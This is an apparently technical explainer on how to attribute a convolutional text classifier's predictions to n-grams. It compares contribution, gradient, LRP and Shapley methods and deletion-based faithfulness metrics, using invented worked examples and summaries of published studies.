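Several of their examples come from networks that classify questions by the type of answer they call for. For "how far is it from Denver to Aspen?", the network predicted that the answer would be a number. N-grams such as "denver" and "from denver" added to the score for that class, but "far is" and "how far is" were sufficient without them. For "How tall is the building?", "how tall" was sufficient but no n-gram was necessary, so the network would have made the same prediction even without "how tall".

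The method also exposed a mistake. A sentiment network classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, but the prediction changed to positive when Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze deleted "not". They suspect that the training set of 2,250 sentences was too small.

These examples from particular texts support the idea that many selected n-grams are dispensable. But Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze give no counts to compare with the 44%. Their test also detects only a change of class, so it treats an n-gram as unnecessary even if removing it lowers the predicted class's probability from 99% to 51%.

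### Larger and deeper networks

The 0.75 setting does not transfer easily to other networks. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the more filters a network has, the less any one of them correlates with the final classification, so the same purity requirement discards more n-grams. In a network with 300 filters like Kim's, a phrase might fail the threshold mainly because so many other filters contribute to the decision. They advise choosing the purity for each model and dataset. The share of values a network can lose probably also varies, since it varied a lot between language models in inneratom-ai's tests.

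A purity of 0.75 is far harder to reach with ten classes than with two, because if all ten are predicted equally often, a filter's class would match only about 10% of predictions before any threshold is applied. All three of the original datasets have two classes, and Jacovi and colleagues warn in their notes that the code has had little testing with more. The code also calculates thresholds from a random sample of texts, so a few reviews in the sample can determine the threshold for a filter that almost never reaches the required purity.

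The threshold method has a more basic problem in a network with a hidden layer between pooling and output, because the filters have no fixed output weights that would identify their classes. For this reason, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, left the method out of their comparison and developed alternatives, including one based on decision trees. Zeroing low values would still work in such a network. One could also assign each filter the class that the network predicts most often when the filter's value is high, but then even the class identity would rest on correlation.

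### Other ways to treat low values

Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, tested a more radical simplification that ignores the size of pooled values. He trained networks on IMDB movie reviews with 500 filters for each window length. For each filter, he found the highest-scoring words and replaced the filter with a yes-or-no test of whether a review contains them. The sign of the filter's output weight determined which class a "yes" supported, and the class with more support became the prediction.

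With one-word windows, these rules reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with the network's 83.4%. With windows of up to five words, the best version of the rules reached 82.0% and the network 87.8%. So presence or absence accounts for nearly all of the simplest network's accuracy, but the larger one gains something the rules miss, either from word combinations or from the size of the scores. Libovický also trained a new linear classifier on the yes-or-no answers, which reached 86.2% and 85.9%, respectively. He concludes that the network's performance can be fully recovered, though the second figure is 1.9 points short. Because the new classifier has its own weights, its accuracy shows how much information the answers contain, but not how the original network used it.

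Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, use filters to find phrases that affect what people do, such as whether a censor removes a post from the Chinese platform Weibo. They optionally split each filter's pooled values at the median. This always puts about half of the texts in the lower group, but it doesn't imply that the network ignores them.

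Ayers and colleagues also leave out filters whose pooled values, on a scale from 0 to 1, vary by less than 0.05 across texts. This seems a sounder reason to discard a filter than low purity, because a filter that passes on nearly the same value for every text can't explain why two texts get different predictions, unless its output weight is very large. For the phrases that remain, they recommend a controlled experiment, such as comparing two texts that differ only in whether they contain dates.

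Del Gaizo and colleagues need no cutoff. Their network has 176 filters and predicts from a surgeon's note whether a heart patient will die or have a serious complication after a bypass operation. To explain a prediction, they compare each pooled value with the filter's average over the dataset:

φ_j = w_j (p_j − average of p_j)

Here w_j is the filter's output weight. A value close to the average contributes almost nothing, and a value well below it contributes in the opposite direction from a high one. Suppose filter 4 of the review network has the invented weight of −0.6 from the first section and an average of 3.0. "Looking and offers" scored 1.22, so its plain contribution is about −0.7, which is evidence for the negative class. Compared with the average, its contribution is about +1.1. The positive sign makes sense because a review with no complaint in it probably comes from a satisfied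 customer. But a reader shown "looking and offers" as positive evidence would not guess that the missing complaint is what counts in the product's favor.

Scores from a larger network are similar. In *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained 150 filters on electronics reviews and scored each pooled value with SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Filter 86 received +1.19 in a review where it selected "no problems". In a mixed review it selected "never disconnect" and received −0.21, most likely because the pooled value was below average. Filter 135 received +0.83 for "is the excellent", and +0.22 for "is the second" in the mixed review, where the customer was waiting for a second replacement hard drive.

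In that same review, "a bedroom" received +0.30, nearly as much as the +0.35 for "great". Zhao and colleagues don't report thresholds, so some of these odd phrases may have scored high enough to count as deliberate. Either way, a phrase that looks irrelevant to a reader can add a good deal to the class score. A display that leaves it out makes the explanation easier to believe but omits part of what produced the prediction.

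## How much a selected n-gram adds, and how much its deletion takes away

In a network with one linear layer after pooling, the filters' contributions and a constant add up exactly to z, the positive class's score minus the negative class's:

z = b + v_1 p_1 + v_2 p_2 + … + v_m p_m

Some networks add a constant to each of the two class scores. The bias b is the difference between these constants, just as v_j is the difference between filter j's two output weights. Since z is also the logarithm of the odds of a positive prediction, a contribution v_j p_j of +1 multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7, whatever the other filters do.

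Jacovi and colleagues use the weights only to assign each filter to a class, but the weights' size also matters, because a small weight can make a high-scoring phrase almost irrelevant to the prediction.

### Why a high score can add little

Suppose a filter has output weights of 0.51 for the positive class and 0.49 for the negative class. Its v_j is 0.02, so a phrase with a score of 6 adds only 0.12 to z. For a filter with weights of 2 and −2, v_j is 4, and a phrase with a score of 0.5 adds 2.

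Scores from different filters are not on the same scale. If someone doubled all of a filter's weights and halved its output weights, the network would give the same output for every text. Each phrase the filter selects would contribute as much as before, but its score would double, which might move it to the top of a list of highlights. A ranking by raw score across filters therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scaling of each filter's weights.

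Contributions can also be positive or negative, so a high-scoring phrase can count against the prediction, as "work overall a" did in the negative review. When two filters select the same phrase, it can count both for and against the prediction. Filters 1 and 8 both selected ". very well" in the positive review. If v_1 were 0.4 and v_8 were −0.6 (both invented), the phrase's total contribution would be 5.78 × 0.4 − 1.41 × 0.6, or about +1.5.

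Listing each filter's n-gram separately can understate how much a phrase contributes when many filters select it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "i am extremely pleased with this tv". The highest SHAP score from a single filter is 0.67, for "am extremely pleased". But four filters selected "extremely pleased", and several others selected longer n-grams that contain it. Zhao and colleagues merge these overlapping n-grams and add up their scores, which gives "am extremely pleased with" a score of 3.75. Merging can also join separate remarks when n-grams overlap in a chain. The second phrase on the merged list, "beautiful colors easy set up", praises two different things.

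With more than two classes, there is no single z. A filter that adds the same amount to every class score has no effect on the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) therefore subtracts a unit's average weight across the classes before calculating contributions. With two classes, this turns a filter's weights into v_j/2 and −v_j/2, whose difference is still v_j.

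The same arithmetic works for single words, because an n-gram's score is a sum of slot scores. With the invented weight of −0.6 for filter 4, the three words of "did n't work" contribute −0.73, −0.58 and −1.59 to z. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe a split of this kind in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*. They calculate each word's share of an n-gram's score, multiply it by the n-gram's contribution, and add up the results for every selected n-gram that contains the word. The words' totals sum exactly to the class score minus the output layer's constant.

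A word's share of the score can exceed 100% or be negative. In "is not useful", which scored 2.86, "useful" supplies 138% of the score and "not" supplies −119%. When a total is close to zero, the percentages become very large, so Cheng and colleagues divide the score equally among the words instead. They also warn that the split may misrepresent the model if all of a filter's scores are negative, and suggest rectification to prevent this. Their rule keeps every n-gram whose score equals the maximum, so if a review contains the same top-scoring phrase twice, the split counts it twice, although the network counted it once.

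### Estimating contributions through a hidden layer

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used networks with 150 filters and a hidden layer of 150 units between the pooling and the output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the pooled values and passes it on only if it is positive. Whether a unit is active depends on all the pooled values, so the effect of one filter depends on the others, and no fixed v_j exists.

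Their method, Grad-CAM-Text, uses a slope in place of the missing weight:

E_kj = |max(∂s_k/∂p_j, 0)| × p_j

Here s_k is the score of class k before softmax, and ∂s_k/∂p_j is the rate at which that score changes as filter j's pooled value increases. Taking the maximum with zero discards filters that lower the score, leaving only evidence for class k. Replacing max with min gives the evidence against it. For each word, the method then adds up the effects of all the selected n-grams that contain it, and it displays the non-overlapping n-grams with the highest totals.

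One of their examples is a lukewarm review of a kitchen utensil, which the network classified as positive with a probability of 51.4%. The evidence against the positive class included "not what I wanted". The evidence for it included "comfortably in my hand", although the reviewer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". Highlighting that phrase may still be faithful to the network, because the longest filters covered only four words at a time and could have scored it as praise.

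If the network has no hidden layer, the slope is the output weight W_kj. Grad-CAM-Text then gives each filter its exact contribution to the score of class k, or zero if the weight is negative. It uses only one class's score, so a filter with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 for two classes would count as evidence for both, even though it hardly affects the choice between them.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output instead and passes the class score back through the network. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, apply it to a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, where it identified relevant words better than slopes alone. At every layer, the relevance scores add up to the score of the class in question. In the output layer, each filter receives relevance in proportion to what it added to that score. Leaving out a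 small term that prevents division by zero, this gives

R_j = W_kj p_j + b_k/m

where b_k is the constant for class k and m is the number of filters. In other words, each filter gets its exact contribution to the class score plus an equal share of the constant.

At the max-pooling step, LRP follows a winner-take-all rule:

R_ij = R_j if filter j selected n-gram i, and 0 otherwise

LRP assigns all of a filter's relevance to the selected n-gram and none to an n-gram that scored 0.01 less. In the convolutional layer, it divides the n-gram's relevance among its words in proportion to their slot scores. For a one-layer network, the result is the same as the split by Cheng and colleagues, except in how the two methods treat the constants and ties.

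With a hidden layer, LRP repeats the proportional division once more. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that if the hidden units use rectification and the constants stay in the denominators, LRP reduces to multiplying each value by its slope. For a pooled value, this gives p_j × ∂s_k/∂p_j, the Grad-CAM-Text formula with negative slopes kept.

Both methods therefore estimate how much the class score would fall if the pooled value dropped to zero and the slope stayed constant. The slope stays constant as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. If one does, the estimate can be badly wrong, even for a very important filter.

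*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a tiny network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, a small change to either has no effect on the output, so the slopes are zero and any method that multiplies by the slope gives both inputs a score of zero. Removing either input alone also changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Two filters that respond to praise could saturate a hidden unit in the same way, and Grad-CAM-Text and LRP would then give neither filter credit for that unit.

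Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input, such as a blank one, and divides the whole difference among the inputs. In the tiny network, with a reference of zero for both inputs, each input gets 0.5. The result depends heavily on the reference, which they recommend choosing according to what one wants to measure differences against. Zero is usually the wrong reference for estimating what deleting a phrase would do, because a filter almost always has another n-gram to select.

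### What deleting a phrase changes

Let p_j′ be filter j's pooled value for the shortened text. If the filter has lost its selected n-gram, this is usually the score of the runner-up, or zero if all the remaining scores are negative. The bias and the output weights have not changed, so the fall in z is

z − z′ = Σ v_j (p_j − p_j′)

Only filters whose pooled values change contribute to the sum. A filter's value changes if the deletion destroys its selected n-gram (unless another n-gram has the same score), or if the deletion creates a new n-gram with a higher score.

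Deleting n words from the middle of a text destroys n + l − 1 windows of length l and creates l − 1 new ones where the two ends meet. For a three-word filter, deleting "did n't work" from the negative review destroys five n-grams, from "all lights did" to "work overall a", and creates "all lights overall" and "lights overall a". Most n-grams created this way are probably harmless nonsense, but deleting "less than" from "it works less than perfectly" creates "works perfectly", which could raise the score of a filter that responds to praise.

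Deleting a filter's highest-scoring n-gram often breaks up the second-highest as well, because the two share words, as "extremely pleased with" and "am extremely pleased" do. The n-gram that replaces the top one may therefore be much further down the filter's ranking.

Since p_j′ is never negative, a supporting filter (one with a positive v_j, when the prediction is positive) can lose at most its contribution:

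v_j (p_j − p_j′) ≤ v_j p_j

Deleting the n-gram a filter selected removes the filter's full contribution only if nothing left in the text scores above zero. So deletion can take only a little from a filter whose contribution is small, but it may take a little or a lot from one whose contribution is large. Similarly, deleting a phrase that an opposing filter selected can raise z by at most the size of that filter's contribution.

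These limits apply to single filters, but a deletion can affect several filters at once, so the total fall in z may be larger than the contribution of the deleted phrase. In the review that begins "i am extremely pleased with this tv", deleting "extremely pleased" would remove the selected n-grams of at least eight filters. The loss can also exceed the SHAP scores for these filters. Those scores measure each pooled value against its average, so a filter whose value falls below its average loses more than its SHAP score.

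For one filter in a network with a linear output layer, each of these measures has the form v_j × (p_j − reference). The plain contribution uses zero as the reference. The formula of Del Gaizo and colleagues uses the filter's average over a dataset, as SHAP does for a linear model with independent features. The deletion effect uses the highest score left in the text. When the measures give different values for a phrase, the reason may be that they compare the same score with different references.

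### A worked example

Suppose a review contains four non-overlapping two-word phrases: "works perfectly", "is excellent", "battery life" and "screen scratches". The network has three filters and a bias of zero. All the numbers are invented.

- Filter A (v = 0.5) scores "works perfectly" at 6.0 and "is excellent" at 5.6. Its next-best score is 0.4.
- Filter B (v = 0.8) scores "battery life" at 2.0. Its next-best score is 0.1.
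- Filter C (v = −1.0) scores "screen scratches" at 2.5.

We also assume that no deletion creates a new high-scoring phrase. The contributions are then 3.0, 1.6 and −2.5, so z is 2.1 and the probability of a positive review is 0.89. The table shows the results of deleting phrases and rerunning the network.

| Deleted | Filter A adds | Filter B adds | Filter C adds | z | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
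| nothing | 3.0 | 1.6 | −2.5 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| works perfectly | 2.8 | 1.6 | −2.5 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| is excellent | 3.0 | 1.6 | −2.5 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| battery life | 3.0 | 0.08 | −2.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| works perfectly, battery life | 2.8 | 0.08 | −2.5 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| works perfectly, is excellent | 0.2 | 1.6 | −2.5 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

"Works perfectly" has by far the highest score and the largest contribution, but deleting it lowers z by only 0.2, because filter A then selects "is excellent" instead. Deleting "battery life" lowers z by 1.52, more than seven times as much, although its score is a third as high. "Screen scratches" has the second-highest score of the selected n-grams and counts against the prediction.

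The label changes only when both of filter A's phrases are deleted, and one of them, "is excellent", is not a selected n-gram. If a tester deleted both of the selected phrases that support the prediction, the network would still classify the review as positive, with a probability of 0.59. The tester might conclude that the highlights were wrong, even though the network computed its original output from those phrases.

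### Repeated evidence and joint deletion

People who like a product tend to say so more than once. When two phrases of praise activate the same filter, max-pooling keeps only the higher score, so the weaker phrase adds nothing to the pooled value while the stronger one is present. If the stronger phrase is deleted, the weaker one's score can become the pooled value. Long reviews contain more n-grams, so close runners-up are probably more common in them. A simple check for a given network is to record each filter's highest score in each text, along with its best score among n-grams that don't overlap the winner, and count how often the gap is small.

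Single deletions cannot reveal this kind of reserve. Deleting "works perfectly" alone lowers z by 0.2 and deleting "is excellent" alone leaves it unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by 2.8. The joint effect is therefore hard to predict from the single effects when two phrases compete for the same filter. When the phrases belong to different filters, the effects add up, so deleting "works perfectly" (0.2) and "battery life" (1.52) together lowers z by 1.72.

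It therefore makes sense to delete phrases in groups based on the filters. One way is to delete a filter's selected n-gram, then the n-gram that now scores highest, and continue until the filter's score is low. Another is to delete every n-gram that passes the filter's threshold. Either way, a prediction that changes after one deletion is more fragile than one that changes after five. However, each further deletion makes the text less natural.

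Deleting an n-gram can also destroy an overlapping n-gram that another filter had selected. The measured effect then comes from losing both, and it might be large even if the deleted n-gram's filter had a runner-up that scored almost as high. A table of the destroyed n-grams and the filters that had selected them would show where the change came from.

Redundancy also makes an n-gram's contribution harder to see when the output is a probability. Losing "battery life" lowers z by 1.52, which takes the probability from 0.89 to 0.64. If z had started at 6 instead of 2.1, the same loss would have lowered the probability by less than 0.01. In a more extreme example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a single input of 100 is converted to a probability and receives a DeepLIFT score of 0.5, since it raises the probability from 0.5 to almost 1. If a second input of 100 is added, each receives only 0.25,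 although each still adds 100 to the sum before it is converted to a probability. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining that sum. For the same reason, it makes sense to measure the change in z when testing deletions on texts that a network classifies with high confidence.

### Dividing credit between redundant phrases

Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a way to give credit to both of filter A's phrases. The idea is to add the phrases to the text one at a time, record how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. Keep the rest of the example review in place and start without either phrase:

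- If "works perfectly" arrives first, it raises z by 2.8, and "is excellent" then adds nothing.
- If "is excellent" arrives first, it raises z by 2.6, and "works perfectly" then adds 0.2.

The averages are 1.5 for "works perfectly" and 1.3 for "is excellent". They sum to 2.8, the effect of deleting both. The deletion effect of 0.2 is the amount "works perfectly" contributes when it is added last, which is one of the two cases in its average.

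Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, use this relationship to prove that effects from single deletions cannot be Shapley values, except in degenerate cases. A single deletion measures only what a part adds when it arrives last, which happens in one out of every n orders of n parts. In their example, two parts of a model play the same critical role, but only one is necessary. Single deletion gives both a value of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero. They add that deletion reveals even less if one only checks whether the prediction is correct, because each part then appears either critical or irrelevant. In the example review, no single deletion changes the label, so this test would find no important phrase.

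The 2016 version of DeepLIFT gave all of the credit for a max-pooling output to the winning input, as LRP does. By 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues had a rule for hidden units that averages over the orders in which contributions are added, but they listed max-pooling as an open question. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed using Shapley values for the maximum itself and described how to calculate them from the sorted scores in about M² steps for M inputs, instead of M × 2^M. For 20 n-grams, that is about 400 steps instead of 21 million.

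To see whether people divide credit for a maximum this way, Lundberg and Lee told 52 participants a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. As a group, the men earned a dollar for each correct answer in the best score, so they made $5. A winner-take-all rule gives the whole $5 to the first man. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men share the credit for the first four dollars and the first man alone gets the fifth. The participants' answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with DeepLIFT. This makes the Shapley division somewhat more than plausible, since the participants knew exactly how the profit arose, but it doesn't make winner-take-all wrong as a record of which score the network passed on.

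The method does not transfer perfectly to n-grams, because removing one n-gram also changes any that overlap it. For example, deleting "did n't work" from a text also breaks up "n't work overall". Using single words as the parts avoids this problem but creates many more combinations. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) tests faster approximations, including on a one-layer convolutional network with max-pooling that classified IMDB movie reviews with 90.1% accuracy. One version of C-Shapley evaluates runs of up to four words. Runs that short rarely contain two separate pieces of praise, so they seem unsuited to detecting redundancy between the beginning and end of a review.

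An explanation based on Shapley values can also miss the runner-up. Zhao and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the pooled values, then assign each filter's score to its selected n-gram. Their calculation divides credit among the filters, but it starts after max-pooling has discarded the score for "is excellent".

### Does a redundant phrase drive the prediction?

In the example, "works perfectly" added 3.0 to z, more than any other phrase. If filter A had passed on zero, z would have been −0.9 and the network would have classified the review as negative. But the phrase fails a deletion test, because the network would have given almost the same answer if the reviewer had left it out.

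Zheng and Raskutti (2026) argue in *MinShap* that contribution and redundancy need separate measures. In their example, one variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. The first two add no information once the third is known, yet their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for the third. To find redundant variables, Zheng and Raskutti use the smallest amount a variable adds across all the orders in which variables can be added, instead of the average.

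The method is intended mainly for choosing variables for a statistical model, but it also applies to a filter. It requires that something that adds nothing to a set still adds nothing when the set is enlarged. A maximum meets this condition, because once another phrase has outscored "is excellent", adding more text cannot make "is excellent" the highest-scoring phrase again. For a single supporting filter, a phrase adds the least when it is added last, so the new measure equals the deletion effect (0.2 for "works perfectly" and 0 for "is excellent"). The condition can fail with several filters, because a phrase's contributions for and against a class may cancel in one set but not in a larger one.

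The smallest amount is a poor guide to what one can safely remove when two phrases are equally strong. If both had scored 6.0, the smallest amount would be zero for each, and removing every phrase with a value of zero would remove both and flip the label. Shapley values avoid that mistake but are also easy to misread. The value of 1.5 for "works perfectly" differs from both the 3.0 that its score contributed and the 0.2 that its deletion would take away.

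If a phrase drives the prediction only when removing it would change the label, then "works perfectly" does not drive the prediction on its own, but the two phrases together do. An accurate explanation would include both phrases and the fact that either one was enough to keep the prediction positive, given the rest of the review.

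## Deletion and keep-only tests, and their results on text CNNs

To test explanations on thousands of real texts, researchers rank the words or n-grams of each text by importance, delete the top share, run the network again and record how much the output changed. Then they do the same with randomly chosen words. If the ranking is faithful, deleting its top words should change the output more than deleting the same number of random ones.

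The random comparison is necessary because almost any deletion changes the output a little. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and tested several rankings on them. One came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs for many altered copies of a text. On movie reviews, deleting LIME's top-ranked words lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.187 on average, while random deletion lowered it by 0.058. On articles about clinical trials, deleting the words ranked highest by attention weights (the weights with which some networks average their words) raised the probability by 0.002 on average. Random deletion raised it by 0.001, so by this test the attention ranking was no better than random.

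The attention weights were more plausible than LIME's scores, since they agreed better with the evidence that people had marked in the movie reviews. But deleting the words with the highest attention weights had less effect (0.129) than deleting LIME's top words, so the attention weights were less faithful by this measure.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and decision flips

DeYoung and colleagues use two measures. Let c be the class that the network predicts for the full text x, p_c the probability it gives that class, and r the highlighted words. Then

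comprehensiveness = p_c(x) − p_c(x without r)

sufficiency = p_c(x) − p_c(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency, because both formulas measure a fall in probability. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies that the class being scored stays fixed even if the network predicts a different one for the shortened text.

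Suppose someone highlights "works perfectly" and "battery life" in the invented review. Deleting them lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.89 to 0.59, so the comprehensiveness is 0.30. Keeping only these phrases leaves nothing to activate the filter that responded to "screen scratches", so z is 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6 and the probability is 0.99. The sufficiency is 0.89 − 0.99 = −0.10, which is negative because omitting the complaint raises the probability above that of the full review.

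Highlighting "is excellent" as well raises comprehensiveness from 0.30 to 0.79 but leaves sufficiency at −0.10. The keep-only test can't detect that the shorter explanation left out a phrase that could support the prediction once the highlighted text was deleted.

Both measures need a cutoff for how many words to highlight. To avoid depending on a single cutoff, DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words:

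average comprehensiveness = (1/5) Σ_q [p_c(x) − p_c(x without the top q%)]

Sufficiency is averaged in the same way. The formula in *ERASER* divides by six, apparently because it includes a step with no deletions, so figures from different papers may not match exactly. The percentages suit long documents better than short ones. In a 20-word review, the top 5% is one word and the top 1% a fifth of a word, so the result depends on how the code rounds.

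Other measures use the predicted class and ignore the probability. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, include two of these decision-flip measures:

top-word flip = 1 if deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class, and 0 otherwise

flip fraction = k / (number of words in the text)

Here k is the smallest number of top-ranked words whose deletion changes the class. If the class never changes, the flip fraction is 1. A lower fraction suggests a more faithful ranking. Deleting "works perfectly", "battery life" and "is excellent" from the invented review, in that order, changes the prediction only at the third deletion, so the flip fraction, counted in phrases, is 3/4.

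A flip is easy to understand, but these measures have the same weakness as the test by Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze. They leave out even a large fall in probability if the class stays the same, yet count a fall from 51% to 49% as a flip.

### When one score is good and the other is bad

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied both tests to evidence highlighted by people, and their examples show several ways for the scores to disagree. (They subtract the fall from 1 so that a higher sufficiency is better. The figures below are the falls themselves.)

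If the probability hardly falls in either test, the highlights are sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, usually because other parts of the text provide the same evidence. In a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the highlights did not include the second attack. Keeping only the highlights left the probability unchanged, and deleting them lowered it by 0.001.

The same pattern can come from a network's default class. Carton and colleagues' network predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. The keep-only test therefore lowered the probability by only 0.029 for a friendly comment where annotators had highlighted nothing, which made an empty explanation look almost perfectly sufficient. In a one-layer convolutional network, an empty text gives every filter a pooled value of zero, so the bias b alone determines the default class. If b favors the predicted class, even irrelevant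 highlights will look sufficient.

If the probability of the predicted class falls sharply in both tests, the network needs the highlighted words but can't reach its prediction from them alone. One example pairs a sentence about a man who "sits" on a couch with a claim that he is "laying" on it. Deleting the highlighted words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.999, and keeping only those words lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the network's failure to learn that the contrast between the two words is enough to determine the answer.

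In another example, the highlights left out the title of the album that a claim was about. Keeping only the highlights lowered the probability by 0.995, but deleting them lowered it by only 0.224, which suggests that they missed something important.

Highlighting the entire text gives a perfect sufficiency of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness, so good scores on both tests don't prove that an explanation is useful either. To detect this padding, Carton and colleagues removed random words from the highlights, a few at a time, and repeated both tests. If the removed words were irrelevant, both scores should worsen slowly. If the highlights were redundant, sufficiency should stay good while comprehensiveness drops quickly, because each word returned to the rest of the text can support the prediction by itself.

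They found redundancy in all three of their single-text classification datasets, especially in long movie reviews. They ran this analysis on a transformer, but the repetition is in the reviews, so on similar texts a convolutional classifier would often still have another high-scoring n-gram after the top one was deleted.

### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) reports deletion tests on a convolutional network with 800 two-word filters. The network sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups dataset into twenty topics. In a longer paper, Arras and colleagues added two networks, one with 600 one-word filters and one with 600 three-word filters. All three classified about 80% of the test posts correctly.

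The researchers used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each. They deleted a word by replacing its vector with zeros. A zero vector adds nothing to a filter's score, so each n-gram that contained the word loses exactly that word's slot score. The other words stay in place, so the deletion doesn't join two distant words into a new phrase.

They compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with random deletion and with sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by the squared slope of the class score:

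sensitivity of word t = ‖∂s_k / ∂w_t‖²

Here s_k is the score of class k and w_t is the word's vector. In a one-layer network, the slope inside the bars is

∂s_k / ∂w_t = Σ_j W_kj f_j(slot of t)

where the sum runs over the filters that selected an n-gram containing the word. The word's own vector does not appear on the right-hand side. If a filter selects "is extremely useful", "useful" gets the same sensitivity that any other word would get in its place, provided the same filters still select the n-gram. Squaring also removes the sign, so words for and against the class look alike. LRP avoids both problems because, in a network like this, it divides each filter's exact contribution among the words.

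Arras and colleagues deleted words in three different orders:

| Posts at the start | Words deleted first | Effect with LRP |
|---|---|---|
| only correctly classified ones | those that most support the true topic | accuracy fell fastest |
| only misclassified ones | those that count most against the true topic | accuracy rose most |
| only misclassified ones | those that most support the wrongly predicted topic | accuracy rose most |

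Accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall when predictions change, and accuracy that starts at zero can only rise, so the comparison with random deletion, averaged over ten runs, is essential. LRP had the largest effect in all three experiments.

Deleting words in order of sensitivity reduced accuracy on the correctly classified posts faster than random deletion but more slowly than deletion in LRP order. On the misclassified posts, deleting the words with the lowest sensitivity had even less effect than deleting random ones. Most of these words had a sensitivity of zero, which the formula gives for any word outside every selected n-gram. Deleting them shows which words the network didn't use, but doesn't identify the ones that caused the errors.

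These results are good evidence that contributions identify influential words better than slopes do. They are weaker evidence about filter scores, because Arras and colleagues did not rank words by them. Arras and colleagues also calculated each ranking only once, for the full post, so it could not adjust when a deletion changed which n-gram gave a filter its highest score.

Topic classification may also be an unusually easy test. A linear classifier using only word counts reached 80.10% accuracy on the same posts, compared with 80.19% for the best convolutional network. A post that mentions "orbit" and "spacecraft" is probably about space regardless of word order, whereas the sentiment of a review can depend on a single "not".

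The networks with two-word and three-word filters lost accuracy faster than the one-word network when their most relevant words were deleted. Arras and colleagues suggest that deleting a word obscures the meaning of the words around it, and they see this result as weak evidence that the wider filters respond to phrases as well as to isolated words. The difference could also be mechanical, since deleting one word alters one n-gram for a one-word filter but up to three for a three-word filter. If that were the only cause, however, the three-word network should have been clearly more sensitive than the two-word one, and the two behaved similarly.

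### Six measures on the same network

Chan and colleagues asked which measures of faithfulness are worth using. They trained a one-layer convolutional network with 256 three-word filters on short movie-review sentences (SST), long movie reviews (IMDB) and news articles sorted by topic (AG News), and trained BERT on the same data. Besides comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the two decision-flip measures, they tested two correlations:

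- The importance correlation compares each word's importance score with the fall in probability when that word alone is missing.
- Monotonicity compares the importance scores with the probability as the words return to the text, starting with the least important.

In one of their examples, they explained the convolutional network's positive prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" with LIME, word omission, a slope-based saliency map and integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual text. Word omission scores each word by its deletion effect, which is how much the probability falls without that word.

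| Explanation | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by flip fraction |
|---|---|---|
| word omission | 1 | 4 |
| integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

The explanation method that ranks best on one measure ranks worst on the other. Both results can hold because the measures test different claims. Sufficiency measures how well the top words support the prediction on their own, and the flip fraction measures how soon removing them changes the prediction. A researcher who reported only one measure could therefore present either LIME or word omission as the best method.

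To choose between measures, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity. For a measure F and two explanations u and v of the same prediction, it is

D(F) = P(F gives u the better score | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating it requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues generated u with a randomly chosen explanation method and v by giving every word a random score between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 such pairs for each dataset and network, and counted how often each measure gave the better score to the explanation that wasn't random. These are the percentages for the convolutional network, along with the average number of times the test must run a model for each text:

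| Measure | SST | IMDB | AG News | Average | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comprehensiveness | 71.39 | 73.46 | 81.73 | 75.53 | 5.0 |
| sufficiency | 71.54 | 75.91 | 77.97 | 75.14 | 5.0 |
| monotonicity | 72.39 | 77.09 | 75.12 | 74.87 | 87.1 |
| importance correlation | 72.17 | 68.92 | 71.82 | 70.97 | 87.1 |
| flip fraction | 63.76 | 70.74 | 57.61 | 64.04 | 39.4 |
| top-word flip | 17.29 | 9.27 | 4.84 | 10.47 | 1.0 |

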